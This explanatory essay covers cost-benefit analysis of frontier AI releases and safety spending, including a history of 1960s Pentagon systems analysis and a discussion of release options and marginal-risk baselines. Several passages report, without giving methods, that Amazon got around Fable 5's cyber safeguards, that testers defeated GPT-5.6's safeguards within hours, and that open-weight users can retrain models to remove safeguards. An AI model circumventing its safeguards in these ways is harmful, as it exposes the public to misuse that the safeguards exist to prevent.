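# Cost-benefit analysis for releasing frontier AI models and funding AI safety under catastrophic risk

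## The two decisions and the ideas needed to analyse them

Cost-benefit analysis is a way of choosing between options by valuing the consequences of each in one unit, usually money, and comparing the net totals. Governments use it to choose among safety rules and public works. Two decisions about advanced AI have the same form, but are complicated by a small chance of a very large disaster.

The release decision is whether, when and how to release a frontier model, meaning an AI model at or near the highest general capability of its time. Its developer can keep the model in-house, give it to approved users only (vetted access), offer it to the public through the developer's own service (general release), or publish its files so that anyone can download and change them (open weights). The developer can also delay release to do more testing. The safety-budget decision is how much a company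 or government should spend on making such models less dangerous. The two decisions affect each other because better safeguards reduce the harm a release can do, and a safeguard is worth more when more people use the model it protects.

### Who decides

Developers make the release decision, but the US government started to become involved in 2026. On June 2, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), that set up a voluntary arrangement for models with advanced cyber capabilities. Developers can give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model, and can work with officials to choose those partners. The order does not authorise mandatory licensing.

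In practice, the government soon went further. Anthropic released its model Fable 5 to the public on June 9, and three days later the government barred non-US citizens from using it, reportedly because Amazon had found a way around the safeguards meant to stop the model from searching for software vulnerabilities. Anthropic could not tell citizens from non-citizens, so it cut off everyone until July 1, according to *AISN #76*, an issue of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety's newsletter. At the government's request, OpenAI then showed GPT-5.6 only to a small group of trusted partners from June 26, and opened it to the public on July 9.

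That delay of about two weeks had a benefit and a drawback. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, testing the model before its public release, found general methods for defeating its cyber safeguards "within hours", and that OpenAI says it dealt with them before July 9. But OpenAI complained that restricted access keeps the best tools from people who need them, including cyber defenders, and should not become the "long-term default".

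The review arrangement may be becoming a licensing system anyway, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls it a "de facto" one. The administration finished its review framework by early August and kept it confidential. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that companies don't have to say whether they took part. In September, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, a senior US official described review by American authorities before foreign partners see a model as "our policy with every new frontier model".

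Formally, though, the companies still govern themselves. On September 29 the leaders of the main American developers signed a voluntary accord with Trump, who said the companies "have to self-police", according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies have since agreed to hire external auditors by December 31, 2026 and to have minimum internal controls in place by January 31, 2027. A developer in December 2026 therefore decides for itself, but would be unwise to plan a launch without allowing for a restricted preview first.

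### The basic ideas

Suppose a company can launch a product in two ways. The cautious launch brings $500 million in benefits and costs $200 million. The ambitious one brings $650 million and costs $400 million. Cost-benefit analysis favours the cautious launch because its net benefit is $300 million, compared with $250 million for the ambitious one. The totals depend on whose gains and losses the analyst counts. A company that counts only its own revenue and legal liability will reach a different answer from a government that counts everyone's gains and losses. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, a research centre on the internet and society, pointed to this gap when he told AP that the American people bear the costs of developers' unsafe decisions.

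Cost-effectiveness analysis takes the desired result as given and looks for the cheapest way to get it. If one testing team finds 20 serious flaws for $2 million and another finds 24 for $3 million, the first team costs $100,000 per flaw and the second costs $125,000. The method is attractive because it doesn't require putting a dollar value on finding a flaw, but without that value a manager cannot tell whether either team is worth hiring. The US government offered agencies both methods and favoured cost-benefit analysis in the 2023 version of Circular A-4, its guidance on regulatory analysis, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A4*.

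Where outcomes are uncertain, analysts work with the expected loss: the probability of a harm multiplied by its size, summed over the possible harms.

expected loss = (p₁ × h₁) + (p₂ × h₂) + …

A 1-in-1,000 chance of losing $50 billion adds $50 million to the expected loss, and a 1-in-10 chance of losing $100 million adds $10 million, for a total of $60 million. Most of that total comes from an event that will probably never happen, so the total depends heavily on the probability assigned to that event. If the true chance is 1 in 200 instead of 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is $260 million.

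Marginal reasoning means comparing the benefit of the next step with the cost of that step. Suppose three successive $10 million blocks of safety work cut the expected loss by $40 million, $12 million and $6 million. The first two blocks save more than they cost, but the third loses $4 million, so the best budget is $20 million, even though all three together would save $58 million for $30 million. For a release, the analyst uses marginal risk, which is the risk the release adds to what would exist without it. If rival models already create a 2-in-10,000 yearly chance of some harm, and the release would raise it to 3 in 10,000, the release's marginal risk is 1 in 10,000 per year.

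Discounting converts future sums into present values. At a yearly discount rate r, a sum X that arrives in t years is worth X ÷ (1 + r)ᵗ today. For example, $100 million arriving in ten years is worth about $74 million today at 3 percent and about $51 million at 7 percent. If it arrives in fifty years, those values fall to about $23 million and $3.4 million, so the choice of rate can determine how much a distant disaster counts. The US Office of Management and Budget at first recommended 10 percent and lowered its default to 7 percent in 1992. It also keeps a separate set of rates for cost-effectiveness studies, and its *Discount Rates for Cost-Effectiveness Analysis of Federal Programs* (2026) states that those rates do not apply to regulatory or cost-benefit analysis.

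### Putting deaths and dollars in one unit

A safety measure costs money and saves lives, so a cost-benefit analysis needs an exchange rate between the two. Economists use the value of a statistical life, which they derive from what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of death. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $100 to cut their chance of dying by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent, on average, one death among them. The value of a statistical life in that group is therefore $10 million, or $100 divided by 1/100,000.

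The $10 million figure describes how people trade money against small risks they all share. It is not a price that anyone in the group accepted for a life, or a guide to what a family or a state would spend to rescue a particular person. The Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016) set the value at $9.6 million, with 2015 as the base year, and about $10 million remains a common round figure in US policy.

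For example, the newsletter Platypus Economics estimates that airbags cost several hundred dollars a car, or roughly $6 billion a year across the United States, and prevent about 5,000 deaths a year. Dividing the cost by the number of deaths prevented gives a cost-effectiveness figure of $1.2 million per life saved. To judge whether that is worth paying, the analyst values each life at $10 million, which gives a benefit of about $50 billion a year, some $44 billion more than the cost.

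The inputs are rough, but they would have to be very wrong to change the answer. At $6 billion a year, airbags would still be worth their cost if they saved only 600 people. If they saved 5,000, the cost could rise to $50 billion. This check, called break-even analysis, finds how far an uncertain input must move before a different option becomes best. Deciding whether to add more airbags still requires marginal reasoning, because the $1.2 million is an average over all the airbags in use, and a second set in every car would not save another 5,000 people.

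Platypus Economics uses the airbag story to introduce the economist Charles Jones's economic models of AI. It discloses that Jones, a friend of the newsletter's author, is on leave from Stanford to work at Anthropic. The airbag analysis is harder to apply to AI. Cars crash every day, so analysts can count deaths with and without airbags, but they have no comparable record for an AI catastrophe, and people use the word "catastrophe" to mean different things.

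### What counts as a catastrophe

Legal definitions provide thresholds for events at the lower end of the scale. In a study of AI-enabled terrorism, researchers at Harvard's Belfer Center define a major event as one that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Stephen Casper, one of the researchers, explains in Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* that they borrowed the thresholds from definitions of a "critical" incident or risk in certain frontier AI laws. At the usual value of $10 million per death, 50 deaths are equivalent to $500 million, half the threshold for damage.

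The most severe outcome people mean by catastrophic risk is extinction. Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic, said in September that AI "could kill all humans", CBS News reported. Anthropic also warns of an "existential threat to humanity" in its share prospectus. Existential risk is slightly broader than extinction, since it also covers an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

Suppose a forecaster gives a release a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing "a catastrophe". The damage figures in the table include only deaths, valued at $10 million each.

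| What "catastrophe" means | Deaths | Loss | Expected loss at 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An event at the legal threshold | 50 | $500 million | $500,000 |
| A disaster that kills a million people | 1 million | $10 trillion | $10 billion |
| Extinction | about 8 billion | $80,000 trillion | $80 trillion |

The probability is the same in every row, but the expected loss differs by a factor of 160 million between the top and the bottom, which is enough to change the decision. A release that brings $1 billion in other net benefits easily passes a cost-benefit test if the forecaster meant the legal threshold, but fails if the forecaster meant a million deaths. If the danger is extinction, the same release passes only if the added risk is below 1 in 80 million. Casper thinks there are credible risks of a major incident within "months, or a year or two, if not now". Somebody who read that as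 a forecast of extinction, or who read Hubinger's warning as a forecast of 50 deaths, would get every later step of the analysis wrong.

The bottom row is less reliable than the others. It applies an American figure to the whole world and leaves out everyone who would have been born later. It also applies the value of a statistical life, which economists derive from small risks, to a far larger one. Someone who pays $100 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of death would, at the same rate, pay $1 million to avoid a 1-in-10 chance, and most people do not have $1 million. Multiplying lives by $10 million works for evaluating airbags, but it gives little more than a sense of scale for human extinction.

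### Other ways to decide

Some decision-makers do not compare total costs and benefits. They may rely on expert judgement, in which people with relevant experience study the evidence and reach a view without an explicit calculation. Or they may set a risk limit, a fixed level of risk or capability that no option may exceed, whatever its benefits.

Older industries have such limits. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026), an April literature review, gives examples from aviation and nuclear power. In US aviation, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. For risks in between, safety engineers commonly apply the rule that an operator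 must reduce them as low as "reasonably practicable". Deciding what is reasonably practicable involves weighing cost, so a limit and a cost-benefit calculation can be used together. AI developers' safety frameworks mostly set limits on what a model can do, as a proxy for risk.

The same review covers the techniques that risk-management standards offer for choosing among options such as deployment, delay and restriction. Besides cost-benefit analysis, these include decision trees, which lay out choices and chance events in sequence, and robust decision making, which tests each option against many plausible futures. Ziosi and colleagues found that the suitability of these techniques for frontier AI "remains largely untested". They also consider cost-benefit analysis a poor fit for safety-critical settings with high uncertainty, and say it deals poorly with public goods and unquantifiable harms.

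The reviewers cite IEC 31010, a 2019 international standard on risk assessment, for this criticism. The objection applies to the method in general and predates today's frontier models, and the reviewers report no case where cost-benefit analysis of a release failed. It still has force, because the result in the table's extinction row depends entirely on a probability that nobody has measured.

The review finds the rival methods little better. Capability limits often ignore outside circumstances that help determine the actual risk, such as who might misuse a model. Developers have no settled way to combine separate risks into one verdict on a model. Asking experts for probabilities may be necessary where historical data are missing, but Ziosi and colleagues call its proper use and limits "underexplored" for frontier AI. Their open problems include which approach can support a deployment decision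 when uncertainty is high and many effects are hard to quantify.

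## How the Pentagon developed systems analysis in the 1960s

Military planners in the 1950s had to choose weapons for a kind of war nobody had fought, between two sides with large nuclear arsenals. Economists and mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation in California that advised the US Air Force, developed systems analysis for these choices. They compared whole alternatives by cost and effectiveness, stated their assumptions, and tested how much the answer depended on the uncertain ones.

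### From RAND to the Pentagon

RAND's analysts did not regard systems analysis as a branch of mathematics. In *Systems Analysis Versus Systems Design*, Wohlstetter (1958) argued that asking good questions and inventing alternatives mattered more than working a model. His example was the B-36 bomber, which planners wanted in 1941 in case Britain fell and American aircraft lost their bases there. By 1943 they wanted it in case the Pacific campaign failed, and after Hiroshima they wanted it to carry atomic bombs to the Soviet Union. An analyst who had found the best bomber for the 1941 purpose would have solved a problem the Air Force no longer had.

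In *The Economics of Defense in the Nuclear Age* (1960), the RAND economists Charles Hitch and Roland McKean argued that defence in general is a problem of allocating limited resources, so choosing a strategy and choosing how to spend the money are parts of the same decision.

*Defense Planning and Organization* (Enthoven and Rowen, 1961) compared the armed services at the time to a college student who gets money by persuading his father of the merits of one purchase after another. The services stated "requirements", meaning numbers of aircraft or men that they supposedly needed whatever the cost. In 1956, Senator Barry Goldwater had urged the Air Force to name its figure and "let the money take care of itself". Budget officials concentrated on holding spending down and lacked the expertise to judge which cuts would do the least harm. The services held on to weak programs because they had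 no assurance of keeping the money for better ones.

Enthoven and Rowen also objected to the priority lists that Congress liked to request, because with a larger budget it may be better to improve or replace something already on the list than to buy the next item. They proposed a different standard, under which an allocation is efficient if no other use of the same budget does at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. They didn't expect anyone to meet this standard and hoped only to avoid choices that were clearly and badly inferior.

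Robert McNamara became Secretary of Defense in 1961 and brought economists from RAND into government, including Charles Hitch, who took charge of the budget as comptroller. Alain Enthoven worked under Hitch and became Assistant Secretary for Systems Analysis in 1965.

Their main instrument was the Planning-Programming-Budgeting System, or program budgeting, which President Johnson later extended to civilian agencies. Older budgets had listed spending by service and by type, such as pay or construction, but Hitch's system grouped forces by mission. The Navy's Polaris submarines and the Air Force's Minuteman missiles both existed to deter a nuclear attack, so they appeared in the same program, where officials could compare them. Its five-year plan showed what each force would cost to develop, buy and operate. This made it harder for a service to win approval by presenting a small initial cost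 and revealing the rest later, which Enthoven and Rowen called "foot-in-door tactics".

A decision from March 1961 shows why full costs mattered. McNamara's officials greatly expanded the planned Minuteman force and cut back the Titan II, a larger missile. James Schlesinger, a RAND economist, reviewed the decision in a chapter of Quade and Boucher's *Systems Analysis and Policy Planning* (1968), a handbook based on RAND's courses for military officers. Little was yet known about how effective either missile would be, so officials chose on cost, but the estimates drastically understated the cost of operating and maintaining missiles. This favoured Minuteman, which was cheaper to buy. Schlesinger thought the choice had worked out fairly well, but only because of later events that nobody could have confidently predicted, and he saw no compelling reason to make it so early.

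Enthoven's office gave McNamara an assessment independent of the service asking for the money. Each year it set out its conclusions on nuclear forces in a "draft presidential memorandum" of about 30 pages. Glenn Kent, an Air Force general who often argued with Enthoven, praises these papers in his memoir, *Thinking About America's Defense* (2008). McNamara went through them line by line, and the service chiefs could comment on them but had no veto. According to American Heritage, the young analysts, known as the Whiz Kids, made enemies partly through their methods and partly through an occasional lack of tact.

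### How much destruction was enough

McNamara's officials wanted a force capable of what they called "assured destruction", meaning it could survive a Soviet attack and then do so much damage in return that Soviet leaders would never start a war. The State Department's *Editorial Note* summarises the calculations that Enthoven and K. Wayne Smith, a colleague from the Systems Analysis office, published in their 1971 book *How Much Is Enough?*. The calculations are in delivered warheads, each equivalent to one megaton, or a million tons of TNT.

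| Warheads delivered | Soviet population killed | Soviet industry destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15% (about 37 million people) | 59% |
| 200 | 21% | 72% |
| Added by the second 100 | 6 points | 13 points |

Each of the first hundred warheads kills an average of 0.15 percent of the population and destroys an average of 0.59 percent of industry. For the second hundred, the averages fall to 0.06 and 0.13 percent. If every warhead costs the same to deliver, the second hundred causes 40 percent as many deaths and 22 percent as much industrial damage as the first for the same money.

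The diminishing returns gave officials a reason to stop adding weapons, but they needed a standard to decide where to stop. They chose the ability to destroy 20 to 25 percent of the population and 50 percent of industry. One hundred warheads would meet the industrial requirement but not the population requirement, while two hundred would reach the bottom of the population range.

Enthoven and Smith called the standard a "judgment" that McNamara had reached and the President and Congress had accepted. The required force depends heavily on it. A standard of 15 percent of the population would have required 100 arriving warheads. A straight line between the two rows of the table puts 20 percent at about 183. If returns keep falling beyond 200 warheads, each additional one adds no more than 0.06 percentage points, so 25 percent requires at least 267. Moving from 20 to 25 percent, the two ends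 of the official range, therefore adds more than 45 percent to the number of warheads that must arrive.

Analysts could not have calculated the standard, because nobody knew how much destruction it took to deter Soviet leaders. In the handbook he edited with Boucher, Edward Quade pointed out that deterrence exists only in the enemy's mind and that analysts have no scale for measuring it. They counted potential deaths and ruined factories instead. Quade warned that a force able to kill more people might deter less if it looked threatening enough to provoke an attack. Assured destruction was therefore a cost-effectiveness analysis with a target that officials had chosen by judgement.

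### The damage-limiting study

Because deterrence might fail, the Pentagon also studied how to reduce the damage from a Soviet attack. Kent spent about a year on this question while working for Harold Brown, the Director of Defense Research and Engineering. *Damage Limiting*, a declassified study from Brown's office, dates from January 1964 and names no author. A larger summary study followed in September.

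The January study compared four ways of limiting damage: sheltering the population, shooting down missiles, shooting down bombers, and destroying Soviet missiles before launch. The September study added hunting Soviet submarines. The January figures for shelters alone assume that 400 reliable Soviet missiles attack American cities. The last column of the table is calculated from the study's totals.

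| Total spent on shelters | Population surviving | Cost of each additional point |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 30% | |
| $70 million | 38% | $9 million |
| $5.8 billion | 52% | $410 million |
| $16.2 billion | 58% | $1.7 billion |
| $22.4 billion | 60% | $3.1 billion |

The original table gives only the average cost per point, which is $750 million for the most expensive program. This average doesn't show how little the last $6.2 billion buys.

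To find the best mix of defences, Kent's team drew a curve for each kind showing how many more people would survive as spending rose, then measured the slopes with a ruler. If an extra billion dollars would save more people in one program than in another, moving money to the first saves more people overall. The mix is best when the slopes are equal, because moving money then saves no more people.

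The same reasoning settled a dispute with the Air Force. Its representative, a general, wanted to aim two warheads at each Soviet missile silo and maintained that one warhead had a 0.9 chance of destroying it. Kent replied that the second warhead would then add only 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.09, to the chance of success. At the study's lower figure of 0.6, it would add 0.4 × 0.6, or 0.24, so the general's higher estimate weakened the case for buying more warheads.

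In the January results, the first $5.8 billion went to fallout shelters. Beyond that, blast shelters saved about as many lives per dollar as missile defence, but missile defence also protected factories, so it was the better purchase. Defences against missiles and bombers had to cover the same cities, because if a city had only one of them, the attacker would use whichever weapon the city had no defence against.

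The September study concluded that the United States would have to spend $28 billion for 70 percent of its population to survive the assumed attack. Kent remembers the best mix as $12.8 billion for missile defence, $5.2 billion for civil defence, about $6 billion for strikes on Soviet missiles, $3 billion for bomber defence and $1 billion for anti-submarine warfare.

That was the cost against a fixed threat, but the Soviet Union could respond by building more missiles. With only defences around cities, the United States would have to spend $140 million for each additional Soviet missile to keep 60 percent of its industry intact, while the missile cost about $25 million. Striking Soviet missiles before launch improved the ratio for the United States, especially if the Soviet Union kept three missiles at each site, where one warhead could destroy all three. The next table gives the ratios from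 the January study by the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, for Soviet spending of $15 billion. A ratio above 1 means that the defender pays more than the attacker.

| US industry surviving | US population surviving | Next dollar, three missiles per site | Total cost, three per site | Next dollar, one missile per site | Total cost, one per site |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 54% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
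| 50% | 62% | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 60% | 69% | 0.9 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| 70% | 75% | 0.9 | 3.3 | 3.0 | 4.3 |

If the Soviet Union kept three missiles at each site, the United States could offset another dollar of Soviet spending for about 90 cents. Once the Soviet Union spread its missiles out, offsetting that dollar cost the United States two or three dollars at the higher levels of survival. The finding that an attacker could overwhelm the defences for less than the defender spent therefore depended on the assumption that the attacker would adapt. Kent's team allowed for adaptation because assuming a fixed Soviet attack would have made the defences look better than they were.

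The September figures show how much such a ratio can depend on one cost assumption. The published study gave ratios of 0.8 at 70 percent survival and 1.7 at 90 percent, so the defender seemed to have the advantage at the lower level. The team then realised that it had converted Soviet costs at the official rouble-dollar exchange rate. When it assumed instead that Soviet missiles cost about as much as American ones, the ratios rose to roughly 2 and 6. These revised figures come from Kent's recollection four decades later, though the January ratios for dispersed missiles point the same way.

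After seeing the revised figures, McNamara concluded that the United States would probably lose this race. Even if 70 percent of the population survived, critics would point to more than 60 million dead. He proposed seeking a treaty to restrict nationwide defences instead, and that year's draft presidential memorandum no longer listed limiting damage as an objective. The study was meant to divide up a budget for limiting damage, but it persuaded McNamara not to spend large sums on limiting damage.

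### War without a probability

These calculations contain many probabilities. The January study gave a Soviet missile a 0.8 chance of working and an American warhead a 0.6 chance of destroying its target, but it gave no probability that a war would happen. The analysts assumed an attack and compared what different forces would do. Quade listed the probability of war among the things that are "not calculable".

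Pentagon analysts could compare many programs without estimating the chance of nuclear war. Suppose two programs cost the same, but the second would save twice as many people in a nuclear war. The second is the better buy whether the chance of war is 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000, because the chance multiplies both results equally.

The chance of an attack does matter in deciding how much to spend in total. In the January figures, full fallout shelters save 22 percent of 210 million people, or about 46 million, for $5.8 billion. If the chance of such an attack during the shelters' useful life is 1 in 100, they save 462,000 lives on average, at about $12,600 each. If it is 1 in 10,000, the cost is about $1.3 million per life. For the last $6.2 billion of blast shelters, the cost per life is about $148,000 at the higher chance and $15 million at the lower. Fallout shelters cost less per life in both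 cases, but whether to build either kind depends on how likely war is. The study left the total budget as "a matter of judgment".

The shortcut also fails when the forces affect the chance of war. Wohlstetter gave the example of a proposed defence for American bomber bases that might have improved performance in a war while weakening deterrence. A comparison that starts after the war has begun would include only the improvement.

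RAND's analysts disagreed about whether to assign probabilities to possible futures. In the handbook by Quade and Boucher, L. D. Attaway wrote that attempts to attach probabilities to different future conflicts would mostly fail. Albert Madansky was willing to use subjective probabilities, meaning the odds at which a person would bet, as long as the analyst also showed how changing them affected the results. Schlesinger thought such probabilities would mislead, because the actual future would very likely be one nobody had listed. Wohlstetter accepted rough judgements that one disaster was more likely than another.

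### Tools for uncertainty

Because the analysts had no probabilities to average over, they looked for ways to show how a choice would fare if their assumptions were wrong. One was the contingency table, which lists the options down one side and the possible situations along the other. The handbook gives the example of a farmer who does not know what the weather will be. Corn is best in a wet year, oats in a moderate one and wheat in a dry one, and each does very badly in the wrong weather. Cane is never the best crop, but it gives a fairly good yield every time. An analyst who reported only the best crop for each kind of weather would leave out cane, which is the crop a cautious farmer wants.

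A sensitivity test varies one uncertain input and holds the others fixed. The January study varied the number of Soviet missiles that American forces could not find or hit before launch. Raising that number from 100 to 250 increased the cost of saving 60 percent of industry from $11 billion to $27 billion. Inputs with that much influence deserve more investigation than those that barely change the answer, which can stay at typical values.

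Break-even analysis was useful in a dispute between Enthoven and Kent. Enthoven argued against aiming missiles at Soviet silos because, if the Soviet Union struck first, most of the silos would be empty. Kent answered that the attack was worthwhile even if only 20 percent of them still held a missile. The January study's inputs give a similar threshold. A Minuteman cost $12 million over five years and had a 0.6 chance of destroying a silo, and the missile inside had a 0.8 chance of working. Stopping one more working missile by defending cities cost $140 million. The two methods cost the same when the share of occupied silos is

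12 ÷ (0.6 × 0.8 × 140) ≈ 0.18.

To settle the argument, Enthoven and Kent therefore only had to agree on whether at least about 18 percent of the silos would be full, not on how many would be empty. Enthoven accepted Kent's case, and the Pentagon began planning for one warhead per silo.

An a fortiori analysis tilts the assumptions against the option that the analyst favours. If that option still wins, the case for it is stronger than the calculation shows. The January study expected that the Soviet Union would do better to defend its cities than to strike American missiles. It therefore gave Soviet missiles a 0.6 chance of destroying their targets, which it considered too generous, and assumed that every American missile was exposed to attack. Even so, the Soviet Union did best to spend its first $20 billion or so on defence. With the chance halved to 0.3, the best mix included no strikes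 on American missiles.

Worst-case analysis assumes a highly capable and aggressive enemy. Attaway considered this appropriate for designing a deterrent but saw a danger in using it everywhere. Every missile defence looked inadequate when tested only against an all-out Soviet attack, and this had delayed systems that might have stopped an accidental launch or an attack by a smaller power.

### What the numbers left out

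Critics complained that systems analysis favoured whatever analysts could count. Quade conceded much of this in the RAND handbook, admitting that analysts tend to overlook factors they haven't quantified, because the model already includes the effects of the others. He also showed what can go wrong when analysts force several results into one score. In his invented example, three weapon systems differ in targets destroyed, speed, American deaths and the cost they impose on the enemy. A formula using the logarithm of the enemy's cost ranks the second system first, one using the square root ranks the third first, and the analyst has no basis in the problem for choosing between them.

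Schlesinger found a deeper problem in the work on damage limiting, which mostly assumed a short, all-out war. In his example, the Soviet Union starts with 800 missiles, and American attacks leave 350 after the first strike, 240 after a week and 55 after several months. If the war ends quickly, the United States should have spent heavily on defending its cities, but if both sides hold back and the war lasts for months, it should have spent far more on finding and destroying the remaining missiles. The best budget therefore depended on how long a nuclear war would last, which nobody could know. Quade and Boucher's contributors still thought analysis was better than the alternatives, because people who rely on intuition have to make the same assumptions without writing them down.

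The dispute became fiercest over Vietnam. McNamara's Pentagon followed the war through statistics such as the number of enemy dead, and critics blamed the Whiz Kids' faith in numbers for reports of progress in a war that was going badly. Enthoven and Smith replied in *How Much Is Enough?* that their office had played little part in the war, which they thought had suffered from too little analysis. They had an obvious interest in saying so, but a body count is not systems analysis in RAND's sense, which involves comparing alternatives and testing assumptions. Their reply is less convincing as a defence of McNamara's wider reliance on statistics. Enemy deaths were easy to report, and like the ruined factories in the deterrence studies, they were used as a substitute for a political result that nobody knew how to measure.

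## Setting out the release options and the baseline

An analysis of a release begins with a list of the developer's options. There are at least five, not just releasing or withholding the model, and they differ in whether the developer can reverse the decision later.

| Option | Who can use the model | Can the developer reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| No release | Nobody, because the developer shelves the model | Yes |
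| Internal use only | The developer's staff | Yes |
| Vetted access | Approved organisations | Yes, but only for future use |
| General release with safeguards | The public, through the developer's service | Yes, but only for future use |
| Open weights | Anyone with the files and enough computing power | No |

Shelving a model is different from keeping it in-house. Staff can use an in-house model for research, but someone could steal it, and it could malfunction while working on the company's own systems.

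### Versions, stages and withdrawals

Developers can combine these options. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model only to a small group of cyber defenders and providers of critical software. In June, according to its launch announcement, it released the successor to vetted users as Mythos 5 and to the public as Fable 5, which is the same underlying model with stronger safeguards. Separate AI systems called classifiers detect requests about hacking, biology and chemistry and pass them to a weaker model. This happens in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average. Anthropic also planned a version for biologists that would drop the biology safeguards but keep the ones against hacking. It released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 to the public and vetted users in the same way, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

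OpenAI instead staged its release over time. Quartz (2026) reports that the company planned to start GPT-5.6 with 20 partners, whom the government approved one by one. The government had requested a preview, but OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) gives another reason for one. The company had already used more than 700,000 hours of processor time on automated searches for general ways around its safeguards, but no test covers every product or every attack, so it wanted to learn from real users whether the safeguards stopped misuse and whether they got in the way of ordinary work. A preview is useful for this only if the developer can still act on what it learns.

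The government's order against Fable 5 in June was an unplanned test of how quickly a developer can withdraw a model. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 p.m., and the company withdrew the model that day, although it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the model came back with a new classifier that, in over 99 percent of cases, blocks the technique Amazon had found, but also flags more harmless coding requests.

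Withdrawing a model doesn't undo what users have already done with it. An attacker who found a software flaw on June 10 would still have known about it on June 13. A competitor that had trained its own model on Fable 5's answers would have kept that model. The developer also has to notice the harm before it can respond, which is one reason Anthropic keeps records of all traffic on these models for 30 days.

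With open weights, the developer gives up most of this control. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) points out that the developer can stop distributing the files but cannot recall existing copies. The developer usually cannot see how people use those copies, and users can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. The same features also bring benefits, such as letting a hospital run the model on its own machines without sending patients' data elsewhere and letting researchers study how the model works inside. *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate*, a brief from the Washington think tank CSIS, adds that open models would make the Pentagon less dependent on a single vendor to maintain its AI systems.

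A developer can move from vetted access to general release and later to open weights, but it cannot reverse an open-weight release. A calculation that treats all the options as equally final will therefore undervalue the closed ones.

### What a release adds

Kapoor and colleagues proposed an early six-step framework for assessing the marginal risk of open models. The analyst identifies the threat and who might carry it out, describes the existing risk, and lists the existing defences. The analyst then looks for evidence of what open models add to that risk, considers how easily defenders could respond, and states the uncertainties. They checked seven earlier studies and found that six had left out part of this analysis.

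In February 2024 they judged that open models' ability to automate the search for software flaws added little risk. They assumed that defenders would continue to have better tools than attackers and that this balance would not change dramatically as models improved. Models have since improved a great deal, and Anthropic says Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. The framework is still useful, but an estimate made with it can go out of date within a few model generations.

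Kapoor and colleagues also warn that their framework is not enough for a release decision, because it cannot weigh the added risk against the added benefits. Cost-benefit analysis does this, but it needs the added risk in absolute terms. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) illustrates why by noting that a 5 percent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 percent rise in deaths from shark attacks.

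The added risk also depends on the baseline, which is what the analyst compares the release with. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, list several possible baselines: human performance, the models of an earlier year such as 2023, the company's own previous model, and competitors' models. Chen and Alaga (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, make a simpler distinction between a world without modern AI and one that includes the riskiest models already available. They found that developers are inconsistent about which of the two they mean.

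Analysts can estimate a pre-AI baseline partly from history. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates each part of a risk scenario without language models, mainly from past rates and incidents, and then estimates how much the models add. Loss of control over an AI system has no such baseline because the risk does not exist without AI.

In the earlier example of marginal risk, rival models already created a 2-in-10,000 yearly chance of some harm, and the release added another 1 in 10,000. Compared with the world before AI, the new model and its rivals together add 3 in 10,000. The 1 in 10,000 is the right figure for the developer's own decision, because withholding the model would not remove the other 2 in 10,000.

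Benefits need the same baseline as risks. If rivals' models can already help an attacker, they can probably help a programmer too. A developer that counts only the extra risk but all the benefits will release too much.

The dispute over Fable 5 was partly about the baseline. At launch, Anthropic described the danger as help that attackers couldn't get from other sources, such as search engines. After the order, it compared Fable 5 with other AI models and found that less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws that Amazon's researchers had found with Fable 5. In one case Fable 5 had also shown how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same. On those results, the bypass added almost nothing to what attackers could already do. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, and it tested only one technique,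 so the comparison did not show that Fable 5 as a whole added no risk.

### When each release raises the baseline

If the baseline includes the latest models, it rises with every release. Suppose a rule allows any release that adds no more than 2 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a disaster. Ten releases in a row could each add 1 in 10,000 and pass, but together add 1 in 1,000. Williams and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that a developer should not justify an open-weight release by comparing it with the previous one.

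Each of the ten releases may have brought more benefit than harm, so the growing total does not prove that anyone made a mistake. But the accounting misses losses when developers use one another's releases as the baseline. Suppose two companies have equally dangerous models. The first release brings society $3 billion in benefits and $4 billion in expected losses. The second adds $200 million in benefits and no further loss, because attackers already have what they need. If each company expects the other to release, each calculates a gain of $200 million and goes ahead. Society ends up $800 million worse off than if both had held back, and the $4 billion loss appears in neither company's analysis. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns of this problem, where each company behaves recklessly partly because it expects its competitors to.

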